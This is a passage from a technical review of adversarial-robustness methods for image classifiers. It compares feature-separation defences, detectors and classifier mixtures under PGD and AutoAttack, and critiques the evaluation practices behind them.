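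Their evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody knows the true features of an image classifier. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which reconstruct a representation from a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. On ImageNet, these reconstructed the representations of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately than those of a standard ResNet-18. This could be because the adversarially trained networks have less superposition, or because their representations are simpler in some other way.

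If Gorton and Lewis are right, the non-robust part of a network might respond to overlaps among ordinary features that an attack activates in unusual combinations, rather than contain a separate kind of feature. They argue that in the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, a new network learns about the classes from the altered images because the attack activates combinations of useful features.

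*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) keeps the distinction between robust and non-robust features and proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by dropping the non-robust ones. Elimadi used the same toy model, with 30 strong features (scaled by 6.0) to represent the robust kind and 70 weak features (scaled by 0.2) to represent the non-robust kind. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. Standard training dropped none at two of those levels.

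The result is clean partly because the setting is easy. The attack's budget is 10% of the average input's length, and that length depends almost entirely on the strong features. The budget is therefore roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature can take, so an attack can completely overwhelm any weak feature. Dropping the weak features also adds little to the reconstruction loss, since an error in a weak feature adds far less than a proportionate error in a strong one. The model also has no classes, so its weak features are fragile but not "useful" in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi describes the setup as an approximation and leaves tests on real networks to future work.

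Other measurements suggest that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder spreads its activity. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

F is 10 when ten features are equally active and close to 1 when one of them dominates. F divided by the number of neurons measures superposition.

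In small networks, adversarial training increased F by up to a factor of two on two-class tasks and reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. When Bereska and colleagues reduced the network to a quarter of its width, the gain in the deep layers disappeared. They suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features for defence, whereas one without it has to drop some.

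These results don't directly contradict those of Gorton and Lewis, who used different data and measured reconstruction error instead of the number of features. But they are evidence against a general rule that robust networks store fewer features, especially in the deep layers where most methods divide the representation. A network with more features may still have lost non-robust ones if it replaced them with a larger number of robust ones. To test this, Bereska and colleagues propose training one sparse autoencoder jointly on a standard and an adversarially trained network, so that researchers can compare individual features between the two.

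## How much robustness do these methods give under strong attacks?

A network that separates its features imperfectly can still be more robust than one that doesn't separate them, and robust accuracy is easier to measure than separation. The table compares four methods on CIFAR-10, with figures from *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, Yang and colleagues (DRRDN), Zhou and colleagues (disentangling fine-tuning), and Wang, Deng and colleagues (the three-encoder model). The last two columns give the figures each paper lists for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training.

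| Method | Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | TRADES, PGD | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature desensitization, standard game | ResNet-18 | 86.82% | 44.35% | 34.46% | 53.30% | 43.48% |
| Feature desensitization, Wasserstein game | ResNet-18 | 85.95% | 59.38% | 37.33% | 53.30% | 43.48% |
| DRRDN | WideResNet-28-10 | 85.76% | 52.32% | not reported | 50.91% | not reported |
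| Disentangling fine-tuning | ResNet-18 | 84.88% | 52.70% | 47.40% | 53.27% | 48.52% |
| Disentangling fine-tuning | WideResNet-34-10 | 88.08% | 56.12% | 51.62% | 52.53% | 49.22% |
| Three encoders, trained on PGD | Probably WideResNet-34-10 | 83.52% | 57.97% | 53.64% | 52.80% | 52.70% |
| Three encoders, trained on Carlini–Wagner | Same | 80.17% | 57.79% | 51.60% | 52.80% | 52.70% |
| Three encoders, trained on PGD with a score-ratio loss | Same | 87.20% | 63.28% | 48.30% | 52.80% | 52.70% |

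The budget is 8/255 or the almost identical 0.031. Wang, Deng and colleagues don't state their test budget, but it is presumably the same.

Six of the eight rows beat TRADES under PGD. Only two of the seven rows with AutoAttack figures beat TRADES under that attack: disentangling fine-tuning on the larger network and the main version of the three-encoder model.

### What the drop from PGD to AutoAttack means

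A model trained with the Wasserstein version of feature desensitization correctly classified 59.38% of test images under PGD and 37.33% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack therefore found adversarial examples that PGD missed for at least 22.05% of test images, more than a third of those the model classified correctly under PGD.

Some drop is normal, and most networks in these papers lose 3 to 6 points. A much larger drop suggests *gradient masking*, in which adversarial examples exist near the image but the gradient gives an attacker little help in finding them. The loss may be almost flat around the image, or so uneven that PGD gets stuck at a small local maximum.

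The overall AutoAttack result doesn't show which of these happened in feature desensitization, but separate results for the attack's four components would help. If the component whose loss is unaffected by rescaling the logits caused most of the drop in accuracy, the likely cause would be vanishing cross-entropy gradients. If Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, caused most of it, the gradients would be misleading.

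The same problem appears across a range of budgets. Bashivan and colleagues also measured accuracy at different budgets and computed the area under the resulting curve, scaled so that the maximum is 1. On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein version scored 0.56 under PGD, compared with 0.32 for TRADES. Under AutoAttack, the Wasserstein version scored 0.24 and TRADES scored 0.25. The claim that feature desensitization stays robust as attacks get larger therefore depends on attacks that miss many adversarial examples.

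AutoAttack also removes most of the method's advantage over plain adversarial training. In the paper's experiments, the Wasserstein version was better by 1.19 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.13 on MNIST, but worse by 0.30 on CIFAR-100 and 0.03 on Tiny-ImageNet.

The three-encoder model has a similar problem when trained with the score-ratio loss. This loss divides the difference between the true class's score and the highest wrong-class score by another difference between scores, so multiplying all scores by a constant does not change the loss. This version has the highest PGD accuracy in the table, but its accuracy is 14.98 points lower under AutoAttack. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which also uses differences between scores, already reduces its accuracy to 50.98%.

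The score-ratio attack may have produced weaker training examples. That would fit the version's clean accuracy, which is 3.68 points higher than the main version's, since weaker training attacks usually reduce clean accuracy less. But it wouldn't explain why PGD with cross-entropy is so ineffective against the finished network. The main version loses only 4.33 points, which is within the normal range.

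### Why the rows are not directly comparable

AutoAttack results can depend heavily on the details of an experiment, even when the method and architecture are nominally the same. Bashivan and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES. Their PGD results differ by only 0.03 points, but their AutoAttack results differ by 5.04 points, which is more than any lead over TRADES in the table's AutoAttack columns.

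How well feature desensitization performs also depends on which adversarial training result it is compared with. Feature desensitization reached 37.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is higher than the 36.14% Bashivan and colleagues measured for adversarial training but lower than the 43.68% Zhou and colleagues measured for it on the same architecture.

Several settings differ between the papers. Yang and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps, and Zhou and colleagues for 20. Zhou and colleagues averaged the network's weights over training, while Wang, Deng and colleagues stopped training early. The networks also differ in size, and larger ones are usually more robust.

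Even comparisons within a paper are not always fair. Zhou and colleagues report every method's results after the last epoch because fine-tuning methods always did best there. This choice may put TRADES and adversarial training at a disadvantage, since they ran for 120 epochs and models often lose robustness towards the end of long adversarial training. Moving from the ResNet-18 to the much larger WideResNet added 4.22 points under AutoAttack for disentangling fine-tuning but only 0.70 for TRADES, which may reflect this disadvantage.

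A more basic problem with the baselines in the three-encoder paper is that some rows seem to combine results from different networks. For adversarial training, the AutoAttack figure of 44.04% is exactly what Croce and Hein obtained for the network of Mądry and colleagues, while the figure for attacks transferred from another network, 79.55%, is exactly what Yang and colleagues report for a network they trained themselves. The transfer figure for TRADES also matches theirs, and the row for feature desensitization reproduces that paper's ResNet-18 results.

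In the table, TRADES appears to lose only 0.10 points between PGD and AutoAttack, compared with 3.31 to 9.82 points in the other papers. That could be because the row mixes figures from two different networks, in which case the gap doesn't show how much further AutoAttack lowers accuracy than PGD.

The three-encoder model's 0.94-point lead over TRADES under AutoAttack therefore does not come from a controlled experiment. The original TRADES network reached 53.08% in Croce and Hein's tests. Compared with that result, the three-encoder model's lead falls to 0.56 points, and disentangling fine-tuning is 1.46 points behind TRADES instead of 2.40 ahead. These comparisons have the usual weaknesses of comparisons across papers, but they show that using a different TRADES result is enough to change the ranking.

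### Small leads and missing tests

On the ResNet-18, disentangling fine-tuning is 1.12 points less accurate than TRADES under AutoAttack but 2.51 points more accurate on clean data. Its biggest advantage on this architecture is that it trains in about a quarter of the time (1,510 seconds compared with 6,360).

Zhou and colleagues did not design an attack specifically against their method. This is reasonable because the finished network has no separate component for such an attack to exploit.

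DRRDN is harder to judge without an AutoAttack result. It leads TRADES by 1.41 points under 40-step PGD and by 2.22 points under 100 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack. It is encouraging that the lead grows and that DRRDN's accuracy is only about a point lower under the second attack than under the first. But AutoAttack usually lowers accuracy by several more points, and by different amounts for different methods, so it could easily reverse a lead of this size.

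### More classes and larger images

CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder, with 100 and 200 classes. The next table combines results from Wang, Deng and colleagues and from Zhou and colleagues. It includes LBGAT, a defence that uses an undefended network to guide where the defended network places its boundaries between classes.

| Method | Network | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
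|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | ResNet-18 | 60.32% | 21.10% | 37.70% | 12.57% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 57.67% | 25.25% | 49.22% | 18.51% |
| LBGAT | not stated | 60.64% | 29.33% | not reported | not reported |
| Disentangling fine-tuning | WideResNet-34-10 | 68.51% | 27.62% | 63.89% | 19.13% |
| Three encoders | Probably WideResNet-34-10 | 56.64% | 27.93% | 46.54% | 20.64% |

On CIFAR-100, the three-encoder model has the highest PGD accuracy in its paper, at 31.78% compared with 30.56% for LBGAT. However, its accuracy is lower than LBGAT's by 1.40 points under AutoAttack and by 4.00 points on clean images.

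The results on Tiny-ImageNet look much better, at 8.07 points above the TRADES figure that Wang, Deng and colleagues list. That figure, in the first row of the table, comes from the ResNet-18 experiments of Bashivan and colleagues. They shrank the images from 64 × 64 to 32 × 32 pixels and used an attack budget of 0.015, about half the usual one. Smaller images make classification harder, but a smaller budget makes it easier, so the net effect on the comparison is unclear.

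The lead is only 2.13 points over the TRADES network that Zhou and colleagues trained on the larger architecture. Another experiment by Wang, Deng and colleagues also suggests that their main baselines were too weak. Their test of nearest-neighbour classifiers includes an adversarially trained network with 19.6% accuracy under PGD on Tiny-ImageNet, whereas their main results list 12.62% for adversarial training. Using the higher figure cuts the three-encoder model's lead under PGD from about 12 points to 5.

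Disentangling fine-tuning comes within 0.31 points of the three-encoder model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and within 1.51 points on Tiny-ImageNet, and its clean accuracy is 12 and 17 points higher. This makes it the better choice on both datasets for someone who needs a single classifier, unless most of its advantage comes from differences in the test settings.

Wang, Deng and colleagues also claim that their model generalises to attacks limited by Euclidean distance, although they trained it only on attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. Under the Euclidean version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, it had 28.29% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 5.90% for the best baseline. But on CIFAR-100 it had 24.31%, below the 25.33% they list for feature desensitization.

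The experiments on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes with larger pictures, have better controls, since every method used the same architecture and batch size. The three-encoder model beat the best baseline under PGD by 7.33 points on Inception v4, 5.57 on Inception-ResNet v2 and 0.61 on a 152-layer ResNet. The baselines may not have trained well, though. MART, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images, reached only 28.31% clean accuracy on Inception v4. On the house-number dataset SVHN, the three-encoder model reached 55.20% under PGD, compared with 51.91% for the best baseline. There are no AutoAttack results for either dataset.

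### The arguments against gradient masking

Wang, Deng and colleagues give three reasons why the robustness of their model doesn't come from gradient masking.

Accuracy falls from 58.38% after 10 PGD steps to 57.97% after 20 and 57.82% after 100. This shows that the attack has almost converged, but it may have converged on a poor solution. AutoAttack reduced accuracy by another 4.18 points, so PGD overestimated the model's robustness.

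The second is that *black-box* attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the network, work less well than PGD with full access. Wang, Deng and colleagues made images by attacking another network, the surrogate, and their model classified 83.33% of them correctly. If these images had fooled the model more often than direct attacks did, that would have been strong evidence of masking. That they fooled it less often is weak evidence against masking, because the same was true of feature desensitization. Its accuracy was 84.74% on transferred images and 59.38% under direct PGD, but AutoAttack reduced it to 37.33%. The three-encoder version with the score-ratio loss was also more accurate on transferred images (87.03%) than under direct PGD (63.28%).

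The choice of surrogate makes this test even easier to pass. Wang, Deng and colleagues trained theirs only on clean images, and attacks made on such a network transfer poorly to robust ones. Yang and colleagues found that DRRDN correctly classified 82.65% of adversarial images made with a standard surrogate, but 72.26% of those made with an adversarially trained one.

Wang, Deng and colleagues report 80.21% accuracy under SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the loss at random nearby points. Clean accuracy is 83.52%, so SPSA lowered it by only 3.31 percentage points. Resisting such a weak attack doesn't show that the model would resist stronger ones. Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, also uses only the model's outputs and is a more demanding test.

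The AutoAttack result is better evidence than any of these arguments. A drop of 4.33 points is typical for an adversarially trained network, so severe masking is unlikely in the main version.

### How much of the gain comes from the split?

In feature desensitization, any robustness has to come from the discriminator game. A standard ResNet-18 had 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack in the same experiments, so the game accounts for nearly all of the method's 37.33% accuracy. Making the two domains look alike creates robustness, but only about as much as training the classifier directly on adversarial images.

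The other methods already include adversarial training, so splitting the representation contributes only what they gain beyond that training. In the ablation by Zhou and colleagues, the two linear blocks added 1.40 points under AutoAttack. Kim and colleagues' module repairs non-robust activations, and its learned mask added 0.94 points compared with correcting all activations. These are the best-controlled estimates for methods that divide the representation, but they may still overstate the effect of separation because the blocks and the mask also add layers or losses.

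The three-encoder model has no such ablation, but its three versions provide indirect evidence. They use the same encoders and differ only in the attack used for training, and their accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 48.30% to 53.64%. Changing the training attack therefore shifts accuracy by up to 5.34 percentage points, several times the model's lead over TRADES.

The main version's random training budgets of 8/255 to 12/255 may also explain part of the lead. Larger budgets tend to increase robustness and reduce clean accuracy, and the model's clean accuracy is 2.67 points below that of the adversarial training baseline. The lead is probably not due to chance, since the standard deviation across five runs was only 0.22 points under AutoAttack. But TRADES might do just as well with the same random budgets, and testing it that way is the experiment most needed to show whether the encoders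 help.

### The wider field

RobustBench ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, to show which methods work and which only appear to. In one version of its CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255, 34 networks scored 58.09% or more, ahead of every method in the first table. The entries ranked 28th to 34th include these:

| What the network used | Architecture | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
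| 10 million synthetic images | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.68% | 60.27% |
| Extra images and adversarial changes to the weights | WideResNet-28-10 | 88.25% | 60.04% |
| Extra unlabelled images | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 100 million synthetic images | PreActResNet-18 | 87.35% | 58.63% |
| Filtering of the training images | WideResNet | 86.10% | 58.09% |

Most of these approaches give the network more images to learn from, and none separates robust from non-robust features. The extra images make a large difference. The network trained on 10 million synthetic images is 8.65 points more robust than the larger of Zhou and colleagues' networks, which has the same architecture.

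The PreActResNet-18 is a close variant of the ResNet-18. Trained with 100 million synthetic images, it is 11.23 points ahead of disentangling fine-tuning on the smaller network and 4.99 points ahead of the much larger three-encoder model. The network trained on filtered images is also 4.45 points ahead of the three-encoder model, although it is listed with no extra data.

Any of the losses for separating features could be added to training on synthetic images. The four methods in the first table used only the standard training sets, so their results don't show whether the gain of about one point would remain with the extra images. It might shrink if training on those images already makes a network rely less on non-robust features.

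## Can domain-specific features detect adversarial inputs and restore clean accuracy?

*VanillaBench* (2026) finds that robust CIFAR-10 models are 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on clean images than standard models of the same architecture. The gap is larger for the three-encoder model, whose robust classifier is 12.68 points less accurate than the undefended network in the same experiments. Wang, Deng and colleagues propose to recover the lost accuracy with the domain-specific vector d.

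### Two classifiers and a switch

Their scheme uses the domain discriminator as a switch between two classifiers:

1. The shared feature extractor and the domain-specific encoder compute d from the image.
2. The discriminator D estimates from d the probability that the image is clean.
3. If D classes the image as clean, a separate network with standard training predicts the label.
4. Otherwise, the robust classifier predicts it.

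On CIFAR-10, D correctly identified 99.86% of adversarial examples and 100% of clean images. Clean accuracy rose from 83.52% to 96.20%, while accuracy on adversarial examples fell only from 57.97% to 57.88%.

These figures are consistent with each other. Every clean image goes to the standard network, so the system has the same clean accuracy as that network. D misses 0.14% of adversarial examples, and the robust classifier would have labelled about 58% of those correctly. If the standard network gets all of them wrong, accuracy on adversarial examples falls by 0.08 points, close to the 0.09 that Wang, Deng and colleagues report.

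False alarms do little harm in this scheme because the robust classifier still labels most clean images correctly. Wrongly flagging 10% of clean images would lower clean accuracy by only about 1.3 points. Missing an adversarial example does far more harm, since the standard network has 0% accuracy under PGD. It therefore makes sense to set D's threshold so that D flags any doubtful image.

Detection itself adds no computation, as Wang, Deng and colleagues say, but routing also requires the standard network. A clean image passes through the feature extractor, one encoder and then this complete second network, which roughly doubles the computation.

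### The attack did not target the detector

The 57.97% is the robust classifier's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, so the detection results apply to that attack. Wang, Deng and colleagues report no attack that also tries to fool D. They also trained D on PGD examples, and they give no detection rates for AutoAttack or the Carlini–Wagner attack.

An attacker who knows about the switch would target the standard network S and the discriminator together, for example by maximising

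CE( S(x + δ), y ) + λ · log D( d(x + δ) )

over all allowed changes δ. The first term favours a wrong label, the second favours changes that D takes for clean, and λ sets the balance. *USAD* (2026) tests its own detector with an attack of this kind, which raises the classifier's loss while lowering the detection statistic.

If such an attack works, the switch makes the system less robust than the robust classifier alone. When the robust classifier handles every image, it has 53.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, and fooling D has no effect. With the switch, an attacker who can always fool D and the standard network at the same time reduces accuracy to 0%.

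An attacker may not even need to target D. D was trained on adversarial examples with budgets of 8/255 to 12/255, but changes of 1/255 to 3/255 can fool a standard network. D may fail to detect changes that small, and Wang, Deng and colleagues do not report results for them.

Other researchers have proposed stricter tests for detectors. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, count a detection as successful only if the detector recognises all of several different attacks. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) addresses weak attacks that get past a detector without taking it into account. It adds an inverted test, in which the attack must find adversarial examples that the detector *does* flag. An attack that doesn't take the detector into account is unlikely to pass both the normal and inverted tests.

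### When the two parts disagree

Adversarial Asymmetric Training (AAT) offers a simpler detector that needs no discriminator. Wang, Li and colleagues classify an image once with the robust part and once with the non-robust part, and flag it if the two predictions differ. They report detection accuracy of 68.8% with AAT++ and 64.8% with AAT on an equal mix of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images.

The description of the mix conflicts with the paper's other results. On clean images, the two parts of the larger AAT++ network classify 88.7% and 93.7% of images correctly, so they must agree on at least 82.4%. Under an ℓ∞ attack on the combined classifier, the robust part is right on 66.4% of images and the non-robust part on none, so they must disagree on at least 66.4%. The rule would therefore be right at least 74.4% of the time on an equal mix of clean and attacked images.

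The figures make more sense as the share of attacked images that the rule flags. That reading would also explain the result for the baseline in the same comparison, a network trained on the altered datasets of Ilyas and colleagues. Its reported detection rate is 4.9%, but its two parts agree on at least 61.8% of clean images, so its accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked images would be at least 30.9%.

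The attack in this test targeted the combined classifier, not the detection rule. When PGD targets the robust part, that part's accuracy falls from 66.4% to 39.9%. To get past the rule, an attacker has to make both parts predict the same wrong class. The non-robust part is easy to fool, so the protection comes almost entirely from the robust part. The rule still has an advantage over a discriminator, because no attack can cause an undetected error without fooling the robust part.

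But the same property prevents the rule from restoring clean accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues use the robust part's prediction for flagged images and the combined classifier's for the rest. When both parts indicate "cat", the combined classifier will normally predict "cat" too. The system therefore nearly always gives the same output as the robust part, and its clean accuracy should stay close to 88.7%, not the combined classifier's 94.1%. To do better, a rule must sometimes choose the non-robust part's prediction over the robust part's.

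### A detector for the seven-feature example

The example with seven features, each matching the label with probability 0.8, shows how such a rule could work. Suppose the attacker makes the signs of all four small numbers disagree with the label without changing their size. If both labels are equally common, each number is then positive half the time in both domains, so the attack can't be detected from any single number.

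A detector can instead flag an input when the four small numbers all indicate one label and most of the large numbers indicate the other. After the attack, the small numbers always indicate the wrong label, so the rule catches the attack whenever most of the large numbers indicate the right one. This happens for 89.6% of attacked inputs.

A clean input triggers the rule in two cases:

- All four small numbers are right and most of the large ones are wrong, with probability 0.8⁴ × 0.104, or 4.26%.
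- All four small numbers are wrong and most of the large ones are right, with probability 0.2⁴ × 0.896, or 0.14%.

The rule therefore flags 4.4% of clean inputs. The domain signal here is a relation between robust and non-robust features, and the input contains no third kind of feature. A network could compute this relation and store it in a domain-specific vector, but that vector would depend on the robust and non-robust features.

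The three-encoder model's discriminator, D, probably detects traces of PGD itself rather than a conflict between the robust and non-robust vectors. PGD fools the robust classifier on 42% of images, and the conflict may disappear when both vectors indicate the same wrong class. A detector that relied on the conflict would therefore miss many of these images, but D detects 99.86% of all adversarial examples, including those that fool the robust classifier.

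Suppose the system uses the three large numbers for flagged inputs and all seven for the rest. An attacker who knows this can leave one small number matching the label. The small numbers no longer all agree, so the rule doesn't flag the input. The vote of all seven is then right only if all three large numbers are right, which happens with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack on all small numbers | Attack that knows the rule |
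|---|---|---|---|
| All seven numbers | 96.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Three large numbers | 89.6% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Switch between the two | 92.5% | 89.6% | 51.2% |

The second attack lowers the switch's robust accuracy by 38.4 points. Under the first attack, the switch is as robust as the large numbers alone, and it is 2.9 points more accurate on clean inputs. Testing only with the first attack, as in the experiments on the three-encoder model, would therefore miss the loss in robustness.

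### What near-perfect detection would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a way to check whether a detection claim is plausible. Tramèr considers a detector that either predicts a class or rejects the input. The detector is robust for an image x at budget ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either predicts the right class or rejects. He proves that any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is equally robust at budget ε/2.

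Given a possibly attacked image z, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it predicts a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and return the class it predicts for that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, suppose z lies within ε/2 of a clean image x for which the detector is robust. If the detector accepts z, its prediction is right. If it rejects z, the search must find at least one image the detector accepts, because x is within range. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of z, and therefore within ε of x. Since the detector accepts that image, the predicted class must be right.

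The argument resembles a standard result about error-correcting codes, that a code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The search in step 2 may have to cover a huge number of images, which makes it impractical for a neural network. The result therefore shows that a robust classifier exists but does not provide a usable one.

Tramèr bounds the detector's error by the sum of its false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's error on clean images. For the three-encoder model's switch, these are 0%, 0.14% and 3.80%, for a total of 3.94%. If the first two rates held against every attack at 8/255, a classifier with at least 96.06% robust accuracy at 4/255 would exist.

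The best figure Tramèr cites for that budget without extra training data is about 79%. It comes from a network in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), whose best result at 8/255 was 64.20%. Newer networks or ones trained specifically for 4/255 may do better, but they would have to improve enormously to reach 96%. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and the robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* have clean accuracies of only 82% to 94%, so none of them could reach 96% under attack.

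This does not strictly prove that the detection claim fails against stronger attacks, because a classifier with unlimited computing time might be far more robust than any practical one. Tramèr considers that unlikely, because adversarially trained networks already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and so seem to lack data rather than computing power. His construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and it uses the extra computation only when classifying an image.

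Results with mathematical guarantees also fit the factor of two. One classifier has a certified robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reaches 37% at 8/255. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) also found that its detector worked better when the underlying classifier was trained for robustness.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. Lee and colleagues (2018) claimed at least 81% at 20/255 for their detector, when the best classifier had 59% at 10/255. Many published detectors failed against attacks designed to evade them.

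AAT's disagreement rule passes the check only because its detection rate is much lower. If the rule detects 68.8% of attacked images and flags at most 17.6% of clean ones, the bound guarantees a robust accuracy with detection of about 45%, well below 79% at half the budget. Passing means the claim is not extraordinary, but an attack on the rule could still reduce the figure.

### Mixing the predictions instead of switching

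A switch gives the robust classifier no influence over images that the detector accepts. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, avoid this by mixing the class probabilities of a standard and a robust network:

(1 − α) · standard probability + α · robust probability

When the robust network has a weight α of at least ½ in the mixture, its confident predictions can outweigh the standard network's. In the worst case, an attack makes the standard network assign probability 1 to a wrong class. The mixture still predicts the true class if the robust network's probability for that class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 at α = 0.8.

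In adaptive smoothing, a modified adversarial-example detector adjusts α for each image. Bai, Anderson and colleagues trained the detector on attacks that included a version of AutoAttack designed for the whole system. On CIFAR-100, the mixture had 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. They claim robustness only for the kinds of attack used in training.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) noticed that robust networks are usually much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Their method, *MixedNUTS*, exaggerates this difference with a formula that has three adjustable parameters, then mixes the robust and standard networks' probabilities with a fixed α instead of using a detector. The standard network can then correct the robust one's low-confidence mistakes on clean images, while the robust network's confident predictions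 usually prevail under attack.

On CIFAR-100, in tests with attacks adapted to the mixture, the mixture raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points over the best robust network and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points. On CIFAR-10, it reached 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy, compared with 95.23% and 68.06% for adaptive smoothing. The robust networks in these mixtures are much stronger than the three-encoder model's, so the absolute figures are not comparable. But the mixtures recover most of the lost clean accuracy with two ordinary networks and no domain-specific features.
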